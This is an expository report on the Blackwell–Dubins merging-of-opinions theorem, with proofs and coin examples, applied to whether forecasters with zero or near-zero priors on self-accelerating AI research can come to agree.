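# Merging-of-opinions theorems and near-zero priors about self-accelerating AI research

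## Self-accelerating AI progress and how a Bayesian learns

A merging-of-opinions theorem gives conditions under which people who start with different beliefs and see the same evidence end up making the same forecasts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known one in 1962. Their theorem applies to Bayesians, people who hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, and it requires that neither person rule out what the other thinks possible.

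The proviso matters in a current dispute about artificial intelligence. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Some researchers expect this to make each improvement arrive sooner than the one before. Others give that a probability near zero, or exactly zero. Both groups read the same benchmark results and company reports. To work out whether this evidence will ever bring them to agree, we need a model of how AI research could speed itself up and some arithmetic about how evidence changes a probability.

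### How AI research could speed itself up

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from this passage. Good's "unquestionably" is doubtful. Better machines add research capacity, but the next improvement may be harder to find because researchers find the easy ideas first.

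Eth and Davidson (2025) weigh these two effects against each other with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI researcher writes one paper a month, on hardware that never changes. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month, so progress speeds up. The threshold is a factor of two, at which every doubling takes the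 same amount of time because the workforce doubles too.

Economists write the same contest as a growth equation. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of computers can do, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then, with suitable units, the proportional growth rate of S is

(1/S) dS/dt = R^λ S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures the return to extra effort. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace if λ is below 1, because they duplicate one another's work, and more than doubles it if λ is above 1. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, growth slows as S rises, unless R also rises. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 for technology in general, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026)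 applies it to AI.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns parameter. For growth to hold steady, R^λ has to rise in step with S^β, which means that S rises as R^(λ/β). So a doubling of research effort buys r doublings of software before growth sinks back to its old rate. Eth and Davidson define r in nearly the same way, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that happens to have its threshold at 1 as well.)

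Now let AI supply all the research. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so R is proportional to S. Writing R = kS, and c for k^λ, turns the equation into

(1/S) dS/dt = c S^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, the exponent λ − β is positive and the growth rate rises with S. Growth is then superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

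Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If β = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one when r = 1.2, and 1.15 times as long when r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under three years when r = 1.2, five years when r = 1, and ten years when r = 0.8. The first three doublings take about 16, 18 and 21 months respectively, so the cases would be hard to tell apart from noisy measurements of the early doublings alone.

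If the r = 1.2 case continued forever, infinitely many doublings would occur within the first four years. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress nears physical limits, so the serious question is about some period before then. Ord also shows that the infinity comes from the particular equation. If dS/dt = S log S, for example, growth outruns every exponential, yet S stays finite at every date. The disputed hypothesis, which this report calls self-acceleration, is therefore the more modest one that AI's contribution to AI research makes progress superexponential.

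The step from S to R is questionable because it assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else limits it. Chan and colleagues list several possible limits: the computing power that experiments need, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and training runs that can last three months or more. If research effort grew only as the square root of S, r would have to exceed 2, not 1, for growth to accelerate. The value of r is also uncertain. Central estimates for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the error ranges for two of them reach below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

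### Three claims that people run together

Much of the public argument conflates three claims: AI helps AI research, AI progress has become faster, and AI progress is self-accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) criticize similar confusions and distinguish a mere feedback loop from acceleration that continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

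AI almost certainly helps AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But many technologies contribute to their own improvement. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and progress in chip design has not accelerated out of control.

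There is also good evidence that progress has become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, began to rise almost twice as fast as before. The date roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can raise the pace once, which would put a single kink in an otherwise straight line on a chart, whereas self-acceleration would make the line keep getting steeper.

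Showing that AI itself caused the faster pace would not settle the matter. The best evidence that it did comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on the question. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. The doubling is uncertain, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

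Even taken at face value, though, those figures fall short of self-acceleration, and the growth model shows why. Suppose that automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten when β is 1 and r is only 0.8. The growth rate jumps to 6.3 times its old value, then declines with every doubling, taking thirteen doublings, a ten-thousandfold improvement, to return to its original value. Throughout that period, progress is faster than it used to be entirely because AI is helping AI research, but self-acceleration is false because the growth rate is falling.

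Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That figure is based on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the economists think are too high. They also think the gain per point has been growing.

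Self-acceleration is a claim about causes as well as the shape of a curve, so a curve that bends upward does not by itself prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for a burst of progress at Anthropic. One is that models are picking up general skills for acting on their own, which could produce superexponential scores on tests of those skills. Another is that AI has made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, though he doubts that this is what happened.

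### Bayes' rule in odds form

A Bayesian's prior is the probability that he or she gives a hypothesis before taking some data into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Moving from one to the other by Bayes' rule is called conditioning. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Then:

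posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds form of Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The posterior of a hypothesis H is its prior times the probability of the data given H, divided by the overall probability of the data. The posterior of "not H" has the same form, so dividing the first posterior by the second cancels the overall probability of the data and leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

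Suppose a panel reports once a year whether the latest doubling of AI software took less time than the one before, with outside inputs held fixed. Its measurements are noisy, so it reports "shorter" with probability 80% if progress is self-accelerating and 20% if it is not. A report of "shorter" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who initially gave self-acceleration a probability of 20% would multiply odds of 1 to 4 by 4 and reach even odds, or a probability of 50%. A report of "longer" would have a likelihood ratio of one quarter, lowering the odds to 1 to 16 and the probability to about 6%.

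A bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Multiplying likelihood ratios adds their bits, so a report of "shorter" carries two bits if its ratio is 4 to 1, and ten bits amount to 1,024 to 1. But two reports that draw on the same flawed benchmark share its errors, so the second adds less evidence than it would on its own.

How far a Bayesian updates depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than its rivals do. Suppose news of faster AI progress has probability 90% under self-acceleration and 60% without it, because better training methods and more computers would also produce such news. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, or about 0.6 of a bit, which raises a 20% credence to 27%. News that AI writes most of a laboratory's code is even weaker evidence if believers and doubters both expected it. Treating the three claims as one is therefore misleading, because evidence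 for the first two can accumulate for years without adding many bits in favour of self-acceleration.

### Three observers

Suppose three observers follow the same sequence of public observations about AI progress. They differ only in their priors, and agree on how probable each observation is if self-acceleration is true and how probable it is if self-acceleration is false.

One of them gives self-acceleration a probability of exactly zero. This is a dogmatic prior, and in betting terms its holder would stake any sum against the hypothesis to win a penny. Few people would announce such a thing, but a forecaster can arrive at it without noticing, by considering only exponential curves and so leaving nothing for any other shape. Another observer has a near-zero prior of one in a million. The last starts at 20%. That is a moderate figure by the standards of the field: Cunningham and colleagues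 cite a 2025 forecasting study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, and a threefold speed-up need not be self-accelerating, so the comparison is loose.)

Suppose the imaginary panel reports "shorter" every year, and each report provides the full two bits of evidence. The observers' probabilities for self-acceleration then change as follows.

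| Prior | After 1 report | After 5 reports | After 10 reports | After 15 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 4 in a million | 0.1% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.999% | over 99.9999% |

The observers with positive priors move further apart before they converge. They begin 20 percentage points apart. After five reports, one is nearly certain and the other still puts the odds against the idea at a thousand to one, though both have seen the same evidence and neither has made a mistake. After ten more reports, they differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

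The observer who starts at zero stays there, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero, and this observer's forecasts don't change either. After fifteen reports of "shorter" in a row, this observer still gives only a 20% chance that the sixteenth will be the same, while the other two give about 80%.

Real data will be messier than fifteen identical reports, and no panel supplies likelihood ratios that everyone accepts. Must these three observers' forecasts still converge when they share the same data?

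## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and its proof

Whether the three observers converge depends on what their priors rule out. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem states this condition precisely. It is easier to follow with coins than with forecasts of AI progress. Parmigiani (2012) summarized the theorem in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". This summary is fair once "agree" and "not too opinionated" are defined exactly.

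### Two people watching a coin

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, describes two people who watch the same coin being tossed endlessly. They don't know its bias p, the probability that a toss lands heads, and they start with nearly opposite opinions about it. One is a sceptic about heads, whose prior for p has the density 8(1 − p)^7, with most of its weight near zero. The other is an optimist with the mirror-image density, 8p^7.

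Statisticians call these priors Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1). Each head adds one to the first number in the brackets, and each tail adds one to the second. The probability of heads on the next toss is the first number divided by the sum of the two. So the sceptic starts at 1/9, or 11%, and the optimist at 8/9, or 89%. If the first toss lands heads, they move to 2/10 and 9/10.

A prior for p determines a probability for every event in the infinite sequence of tosses, such as "the first toss lands heads" or "more than half of all tosses land heads in the long run". Q denotes the sceptic's probabilities for these events, and P denotes the optimist's.

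Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In plain words, the optimist rules out nothing that the sceptic thinks possible. Here the condition holds in both directions, because each density is positive at every p between 0 and 1. (Any single infinite sequence has probability zero for both watchers, but that does no harm, because they agree about it.)

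It fails for two people who are each certain of a different bias, say 0.30 and 0.75. The first assigns probability one to the event that the share of heads tends to 0.30, and the second assigns it probability zero, so their probability assignments are mutually singular.

The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest gap between their probabilities for any single event. After n tosses, each watcher conditions on the results so far and forecasts the entire future from toss n + 1 onwards. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between the two forecasts. The watchers' opinions merge if dₙ shrinks to zero. This is a demanding kind of agreement because it covers the next toss, the number of heads in the next thousand tosses and the long-run share of heads all at once.

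### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ tends to zero with Q-probability one. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then dₙ tends to zero with P-probability one.

"With Q-probability one" means that the person whose probabilities are Q is certain that the two forecasts will merge, though someone else may be less sure. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2024) stresses that, on a Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only one Bayesian's beliefs about how the forecasts will develop.

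In an exercise from the QuantEcon lecture, absolute continuity holds in only one direction. A narrow-minded watcher is certain that p is below one half and has a uniform prior over that range. A broad-minded watcher has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The narrow watcher's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the broad watcher's, but not the reverse, because the broad watcher gives a 50% chance to a long-run majority of heads and the narrow watcher gives it none. The narrow watcher is therefore certain that they will come to agree, while the broad watcher gives agreement a 50% chance.

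In this case, the narrow forecast is the broad forecast conditional on p being below one half, so dₙ equals the broad watcher's current probability that p is above one half. If the coin's bias is 0.4, dₙ falls to zero and the forecasts merge. If the bias is 0.6, dₙ rises to one, its maximum, even though the narrow watcher was certain that it would fall to zero.

There is an easy way to make sure that the condition holds. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, discuss a stronger assumption that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer call a grain of truth. It requires P to be a mixture

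P = εQ + (1 − ε)R

where ε is a positive number and R is any other probability assignment. An event with probability zero under P must then have probability zero under Q, or the term εQ would make P positive. It makes no difference to the conclusion whether ε is a half or one in a trillion.

### The proof

The proof tracks the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the probability that the sceptic originally gave to the first n tosses divided by the probability that the optimist gave them. The ratio starts at 1. After the first toss, it becomes (1/9)/(8/9) = 1/8 if the coin lands heads and 8 if it lands tails. The optimist expects heads with probability 8/9, so the optimist's average for the new ratio is 8/9 × 1/8 + 1/9 × 8 = 1, the same as its starting value.

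The same holds at every later toss. Suppose the ratio is now Zₙ, and the optimist gives heads probability a while the sceptic gives it probability b. Under the optimist's probabilities, the ratio moves to Zₙ × b/a with probability a and to Zₙ × (1 − b)/(1 − a) with probability 1 − a. Its expected next value is Zₙb + Zₙ(1 − b), which is Zₙ. This makes the ratio a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

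Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. The idea behind the proof is that a gambler with a limited stake can't expect to profit from a fair game. If the ratio kept swinging between 1 and 2 forever, the gambler could buy whenever it fell to 1, sell whenever it reached 2, and expect to make any amount of money.

We call the limit Z. For the two coin-watchers, Z is the ratio of the sceptic's prior density to the optimist's at p, the long-run share of heads, which is ((1 − p)/p)^7. If p is 0.65, Z is about 1/76. So however long they watch, the probability the optimist gave to the observed tosses ends up only about 76 times the sceptic's, a difference of a little over six bits. Further tosses then barely change the ratio, because the two forecasts have become too similar.

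Absolute continuity enters at this point. The average of Zₙ is 1 at every date, but the average of the limit can be lower. With the two people who are certain of different coins, Zₙ sinks to zero with P-probability one, and what keeps its average at 1 is a set of ever rarer sequences on which it is enormous. Absolute continuity prevents this. It guarantees (by the Radon–Nikodym theorem) that Z converts P-probabilities into Q-probabilities exactly:

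Q(E) = the P-average of Z, counted as zero wherever E does not happen

Let E be the event that Z = 0. Then the right-hand side is an average of zeros, so Q(E) = 0. The sceptic is therefore certain that Z, the limit of the likelihood ratio, is positive.

The next step ties Z to the distance between the forecasts. After n tosses, the sceptic's probability for any particular future is Z/Zₙ times the optimist's, since the full conversion factor is Z and the tosses already seen account for Zₙ of it. To find the event on which they differ most, collect all the futures that the sceptic thinks likelier than the optimist does, those for which Z/Zₙ is above 1. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the sceptic's excess on these futures equals the shortfall on all the others. The largest gap is thus half of the total difference:

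dₙ = (the P-average of |Z − Zₙ|, given the first n tosses) / (2Zₙ)

The denominator tends to 2Z, which is positive, so it remains to show that the numerator tends to zero. The convergence of Zₙ to Z does not guarantee this, because an average can stay large while typical values shrink if a few rare sequences have huge values. So the proof splits Z into the parts below and above some high level M. The part below M is bounded, so its average error tends to zero. The part above M contributes, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M. Z is finite on any given sequence, so this contribution is zero once M is large enough. The numerator therefore tends to zero, and so does dₙ.

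If P contains a grain of truth, the cut-off is unnecessary because P assigns every event at least ε times its Q-probability, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/ε.

This argument doesn't imply that dₙ falls at every step. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes. P makes them equally likely, and Q gives them probabilities of 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so the distance is 0.2. An observation then reveals whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. This raises the expected distance to 0.23 under Q and 0.30 under P. One more observation reveals the outcome and brings the distance to zero. It is therefore consistent with the theorem that the two observers with positive priors in the earlier table drew apart for five years before they converged.

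### How long merging takes

QuantEcon simulated the sceptic and the optimist on a coin with a bias of 0.65. On one simulated path of 600 tosses, dₙ fell from 0.99 to 0.23.

The distance was still 0.23 after so much shared evidence because dₙ covers the whole future, not just the next toss. About 64% of the tosses had landed heads, and the sceptic gave the next toss a 63.5% chance of heads while the optimist gave it 64.7%. But an infinite run of tosses would reveal p exactly, so in this model dₙ equals the distance between the watchers' posteriors for p. Each posterior had a standard deviation of about 0.02, and their centres were just over 0.01 apart, so the watchers could still differ by 23 percentage points over whether the long-run share of heads would be above 64%.

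The theorem does not guarantee merging on this path. Both watchers' smooth priors give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65, and the theorem allows exceptions of probability zero. Their opinions still merge because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, both posteriors approach the same bell curve.

To match the theorem's setting, QuantEcon also drew 80 coins at random from the sceptic's prior. Merging was slower: after 500 tosses the average distance was 0.49, and only 14% of the paths had fallen below 0.30. After 2,000 tosses the average was 0.30, and 68% of the paths were below that level. On the slowest paths the coin's bias was under 0.004, where the optimist's prior puts almost no weight.

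For a coin with a bias of 0.65, the average distance is 0.52 after 100 tosses, 0.18 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000. It falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. The distance depends on the gap between the centres of the two posteriors relative to their width. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the width in proportion to 1/√n, so their ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

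That rate is specific to these smooth priors, and no rate holds for every pair of observers who satisfy the condition. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, while the other assigns probability ε to that bias and the rest to a bias of 20%. The condition for the certain observer to expect merging holds for every positive ε. Each toss changes the second observer's odds between the two biases by at most a factor of four, so N tosses change them by at most a factor of 4^N. For any N, even a million, if ε is a tenth of 4^(−N), the distance is still above 0.9 after N tosses, whatever their outcomes. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the theorem cannot give a number of tosses that is enough for every pair. The proof doesn't give one either, because Doob's result establishes that Zₙ converges but not how quickly.

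Vovk describes it as an open problem to find explicit bounds for forecasts of the entire future. Such bounds do exist for forecasts of the next observation. One of them concerns a bettor who starts with one unit of play money against each of two forecasters and bets at the odds that they announce. The bettor has a strategy that guarantees, at every date,

ln K₁ + ln K₂ ≥ d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

Here K₁ and K₂ are the bettor's current holdings against the two forecasters, and each d on the right is the total variation distance between their forecasts of a single observation. If the bettor using this strategy never turns one unit into 1,000 against either forecaster, the squared distances add up to at most 2 ln 1,000, or about 13.8. The forecasters can then differ by ten percentage points or more on at most 1,381 occasions. But the bound doesn't limit when those occasions occur. They might come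 in the first few years or be spread over centuries.

### Why the condition is nearly unavoidable

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that no proof can do without absolute continuity. If P gives positive probability to every finite run of tosses and merges with Q, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

Suppose that P and Q are ordinary probabilities, and that some event E has probability zero under P and positive probability under Q. Conditioning on a finite run of tosses leaves P's probability for E at zero. If E is true, then with Q-probability one, Q's probability for E tends to one as the tosses come in. The gap between the two forecasts of E then tends to one, so the forecasts don't merge.

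Pomatto and colleagues call the condition "(essentially) necessary" because of the proviso about finite runs. If P gives probability zero to a run that then occurs, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the observer should believe next, and the observer could simply adopt the other person's forecast. (The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up in the usual way, which some philosophers dispute.)

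Vovk gives an example of a small violation of absolute continuity, in which two forecasters agree perfectly except that each gives a one-in-a-million chance to an event that the other rules out. Absolute continuity fails in both directions, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply. But it does apply to either forecaster's probabilities conditional on their own one-in-a-million event not happening. Each forecaster can therefore still expect merging with a probability of at least 999,999 in a million. A violation of absolute continuity can prevent merging only on the events that one of the forecasters has ruled out.

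Miller and Sanchirico explain the condition in terms of bets. Suppose one person gives an event the probability a, and another gives it a lower probability b. The first person receives (2 − a − b)/(a − b) dollars from the second if the event happens and pays the second (a + b)/(a − b) dollars if it doesn't. Each expects to win exactly one dollar, so both are willing to bet. For the two people who are certain that the coin's bias is 0.75 and 0.30, the believer in 0.75 receives $2.11 for heads and pays $2.33 for tails on each toss.

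Now suppose that two observers disagree by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. They can then make infinitely many of these bets, starting each one after the last is settled. The minimum disagreement keeps the stakes bounded, so the law of large numbers applies, and each observer is certain of winning an average of a dollar per bet in the long run. They cannot both be right, so an outcome that one considers certain has probability zero for the other, which contradicts absolute continuity. This gives another proof of the theorem, without Doob's result.

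Miller and Sanchirico offer it partly as a criticism. If endless disagreement always amounts to a dispute over what is possible, then assuming absolute continuity means assuming most of the agreement that the theorem establishes. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Someone who treats all sequences of a given length as equally likely is certain that the long-run share of heads will be one half, despite seeming open-minded. Nobody can give positive weight to every possible probability assignment, because there are uncountably many. The criticism is strongest against observers with arbitrary priors over everything that could happen, and weaker against people choosing among a short list of hypotheses, who can give each one a positive probability and so have a grain of truth whichever is correct.

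Vovk drops the condition and changes the conclusion. His bettor, who may never go into debt, has a strategy that guarantees one of two results. Either the two forecasts of the entire future converge, or they differ forever and the bettor's play money grows without limit against at least one of the forecasters, which discredits that forecaster.

### Forecasts of the near future

Most decisions don't depend on the entire future. In game theory, a player usually cares less about a payoff the later it comes, so forecasts of the next several rounds are enough. In *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, Kalai and Lehrer (1994) therefore introduced weak merging, in which two observers' forecasts converge over every fixed number of future observations. Noguchi (2015) notes in *Merging with a set of probability measures* that this is equivalent to convergence of their forecasts for the next observation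 alone.

A QuantEcon exercise shows how forecasts of the next observation can merge while forecasts of the entire future do not. Two people watch a series of noisy measurements whose errors have a standard deviation of one. One expects every measurement to average zero, and the other expects a bias of 2/√m in the m-th measurement. After 100 measurements, their forecasts of the next one are only 0.08 apart in total variation, and the gap keeps shrinking. But their forecasts of the entire future stay at a distance of one, because the bias fades so slowly that the remaining measurements still contain unlimited evidence about who is right. If the bias were 2/m instead, the remaining evidence would be finite, and the distance for the entire future would be about 0.08 after 100 measurements.

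Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), weakened the requirement further. Almost weak merging requires only that forecasts of the near future become close, except on a share of dates that shrinks to zero. They found many cases in which it holds without absolute continuity. One sufficient condition is that an observer's prior be diffused around the other probability assignment, roughly as when someone spreads belief smoothly over the possible biases of a coin.

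Noguchi shows that a single prior can weakly merge with every process whose observations are independent and follow the same distribution, and that a single prior can do so with every process in which the next observation depends only on some fixed number of recent ones. But no prior can weakly merge with every possible process. For any prior, there is a sequence of coin tosses in which each toss lands on the side the prior makes less likely given the earlier tosses. A forecaster using that prior gives the correct side a probability of at most one half on every toss.

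According to *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), two priors drawn at random, under a very permissive definition of "random", have no chance of merging even weakly, that is, in their forecasts of the next observation. People's priors are not random in this way, because people read the same textbooks and consider similar hypotheses. This shared structure allows common data to bring their opinions together.

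### Agreement with each other and agreement with the truth

So far P and Q have represented two people's opinions. Pomatto and colleagues point out that Q can also represent the process that generates the data. In that case, if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to an observer's probabilities P, the observer's forecasts of the entire future eventually become accurate.

The coin-watchers fail this test, even though their priors give every range of biases a positive probability. If the true bias is 0.65, the share of heads tends to exactly 0.65 with true probability one, but each watcher gives that event probability zero before the first toss and after every toss. The distance between either watcher's forecast and the truth therefore stays at one. The watchers do merge with each other, since the distance between their forecasts goes to zero. They merge only weakly with the truth, in that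 their forecasts for the next toss approach the correct 65%.

The smooth prior prevents merging because it gives zero probability to every exact value of the bias. A watcher who is sure that the bias is one of the 99 values 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99, and gives each a positive probability, has a grain of truth if the bias is 0.65, so this watcher's forecasts of the entire future merge with the truth. In practice the smooth prior is hardly worse, since no finite run of tosses can establish that a bias is exactly 0.65.

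A more serious failure occurs when two people leave out the same possibilities. Suppose both watchers are certain that the coin's bias is below one half, but one spreads the prior evenly over that range and the other favours the upper end. They agree about what is possible, so each is certain that their forecasts will merge. If the coin's bias is actually 0.65, both posteriors concentrate near one half, the upper limit of that range, and the distance between them shrinks to zero. Both watchers end up forecasting a nearly even chance of heads on the next toss, even though 65% of the tosses land heads.

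## When the theorem covers zero and near-zero priors on self-acceleration

One side of the dispute over AI progress rules out something the other thinks possible, so whether they ever agree depends on who is right. The applications to AI below were derived for this report from theorems in the works named alongside them.

### A zero prior against an open one

Let D be a forecast that assumes no self-acceleration, and E a forecast that assumes it. Each gives a probability to every event in the data stream, the endless sequence of public observations. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's nicknames for the two cases, "fizzle" and "foom".

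D and E are mutually singular if some long-run event has probability one under E and zero under D. One such event is that the imaginary panel, which reports "shorter" or "longer" every year, reports "shorter" more than half the time in the long run. The long-run share of "shorter" reports is 80% under E and 20% under D.

An observer with a dogmatic prior holds D. An open observer holds the mixture

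M = (1 − ε)D + εE

where ε is the open observer's prior for self-acceleration, say 20%. M has a grain of truth if D is right, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the holder of D is certain that the two forecasts will merge.

The open observer is less sure that the forecasts will merge. After n reports, the open observer's forecast is still a mixture of D and E, but the weight on E is now wₙ, the current probability of self-acceleration. D and E stay at distance one whatever the panel reports, so the distance between the two observers' forecasts is exactly wₙ. If D is right, wₙ falls to zero and the forecasts merge, but if E is right, wₙ rises to one and they end up as far apart as possible. The open observer gives this permanent disagreement a probability of ε, or 20%.

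So the dogmatic observer, who is certain that the data will change the other's mind, is more confident than the other that they will agree.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove a general version of this result, which they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any probability assignment P splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, with some weight δ, and a part that is mutually singular with Q, with weight 1 − δ. The holder of P must give probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to the distance tending to one. They cannot coherently expect the distance to settle at 0.6 or to swing forever. For the open observer facing D, δ is 1 − ε.

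The law requires every finite record with positive probability under P to have positive probability under Q too. The panel meets this requirement because every finite run of reports has positive probability under both D and E.

### What a tiny positive weight changes

Now replace the dogmatic observer with one who has a near-zero prior η and holds

N = (1 − η)D + ηE

An event has probability zero under N or under M only if it has probability zero under both D and E. The two observers therefore agree about which events are possible, and each is certain that their forecasts will merge. This holds whether η is one in a million or 10^(−100).

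Nielsen and Stewart point out that two people can assign an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 without violating absolute continuity, but they violate it if one assigns 0.000001 and the other zero.

The size of η still affects how far apart the two observers' forecasts can get before they converge. If ε is 20% and η is one in a million, the open observer's odds on self-acceleration are always 250,000 times the other observer's, so their forecasts can differ by up to 99.6 percentage points. Over the whole record, though, the open observer can outpredict the other by at most 17.6 bits, because the observations are never more than ε/η, or 200,000, times as probable under M as under N. The open observer's lead over the holder of D has no limit if E is right.

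If the observations follow either D or E, both M and N have a grain of truth, so both observers' forecasts also become accurate.

### Exclusions hidden in a model's form

Forecasters rarely assign zero probability explicitly; more often they do it by choosing a family of curves and spreading a prior over its parameters, which gives zero probability to everything outside the family.

This is easy to do for the returns parameter r. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress will probably accelerate, at least initially. If we spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, 58% of it lies above 1.

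A sceptic might accept the same distribution but cut it off at 1, arguing that ideas always get harder to find quickly enough to keep r from going higher. Like the coin-watcher who is certain that the bias is below one half, this sceptic has ruled out the higher values, despite seeming open-minded about r anywhere from 0.4 to 1. If endless data would reveal r, the distance between the sceptic's forecast and the uncut one equals the uncut distribution's current probability that r is above 1. That probability starts at 58%, and the holder of the uncut distribution gives the same probability to permanent disagreement.

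If r is actually 1.2, the sceptic's posterior concentrates just below 1. With β = 1 and r = 0.99, each doubling would take 0.7% longer than the one before, so the sceptic becomes increasingly confident that growth is almost exactly exponential, when each doubling actually takes 13% less time than the last.

A forecaster who considers only exponential curves has the same problem, even with a prior that allows any growth rate. Suppose AI software has doubled t² times after t years. It doubles once in the first year, three times in the second and five times in the third. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate, and starts with no firm view of that rate, will estimate it by the average so far. After ten years the average is 10 doublings a year, but the software doubles 21 times in the next year. The estimate rises every year but is always less than half the number of doublings in the following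 year.

Miller and Sanchirico's description of absolute continuity helps to find such exclusions. For every conceivable statistic, if one observer is certain that it will settle at a particular value, the other must be certain of it too. For the exponential forecaster, one such statistic is the average growth rate in the second half of the record minus the average in the first half. With independent errors of a fixed size, this forecaster is certain that the difference tends to zero, whatever the growth rate turns out to be. In the example, the difference grows without limit.

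### Why surprises may not help

One might expect a sufficiently shocking result to force the holder of D to reconsider. Whether it does depends on the measurement errors.

If the errors follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, so no measurement is impossible under D. A single reading at least five standard deviations above D's curve has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Fifteen "shorter" reports in a row from the panel have a probability of one in 30 billion under D and 3.5% under E. Someone who holds D can still condition on such a record, and will attribute it to bad luck. D rules out only an event in the whole infinite sequence, which nobody ever finishes observing.

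A forecaster who is also unsure how large the errors are may not even be surprised. In the example with t² doublings, the ten yearly figures run from 1 to 19. If the errors had a known standard deviation of one doubling, the exponential forecaster would consider the next figure, 21, extremely improbable. But a forecaster who estimates the standard deviation from the same data will put it at about six. The figure of 21 is then less than two standard deviations above the average, so the forecaster treats the acceleration as noise.

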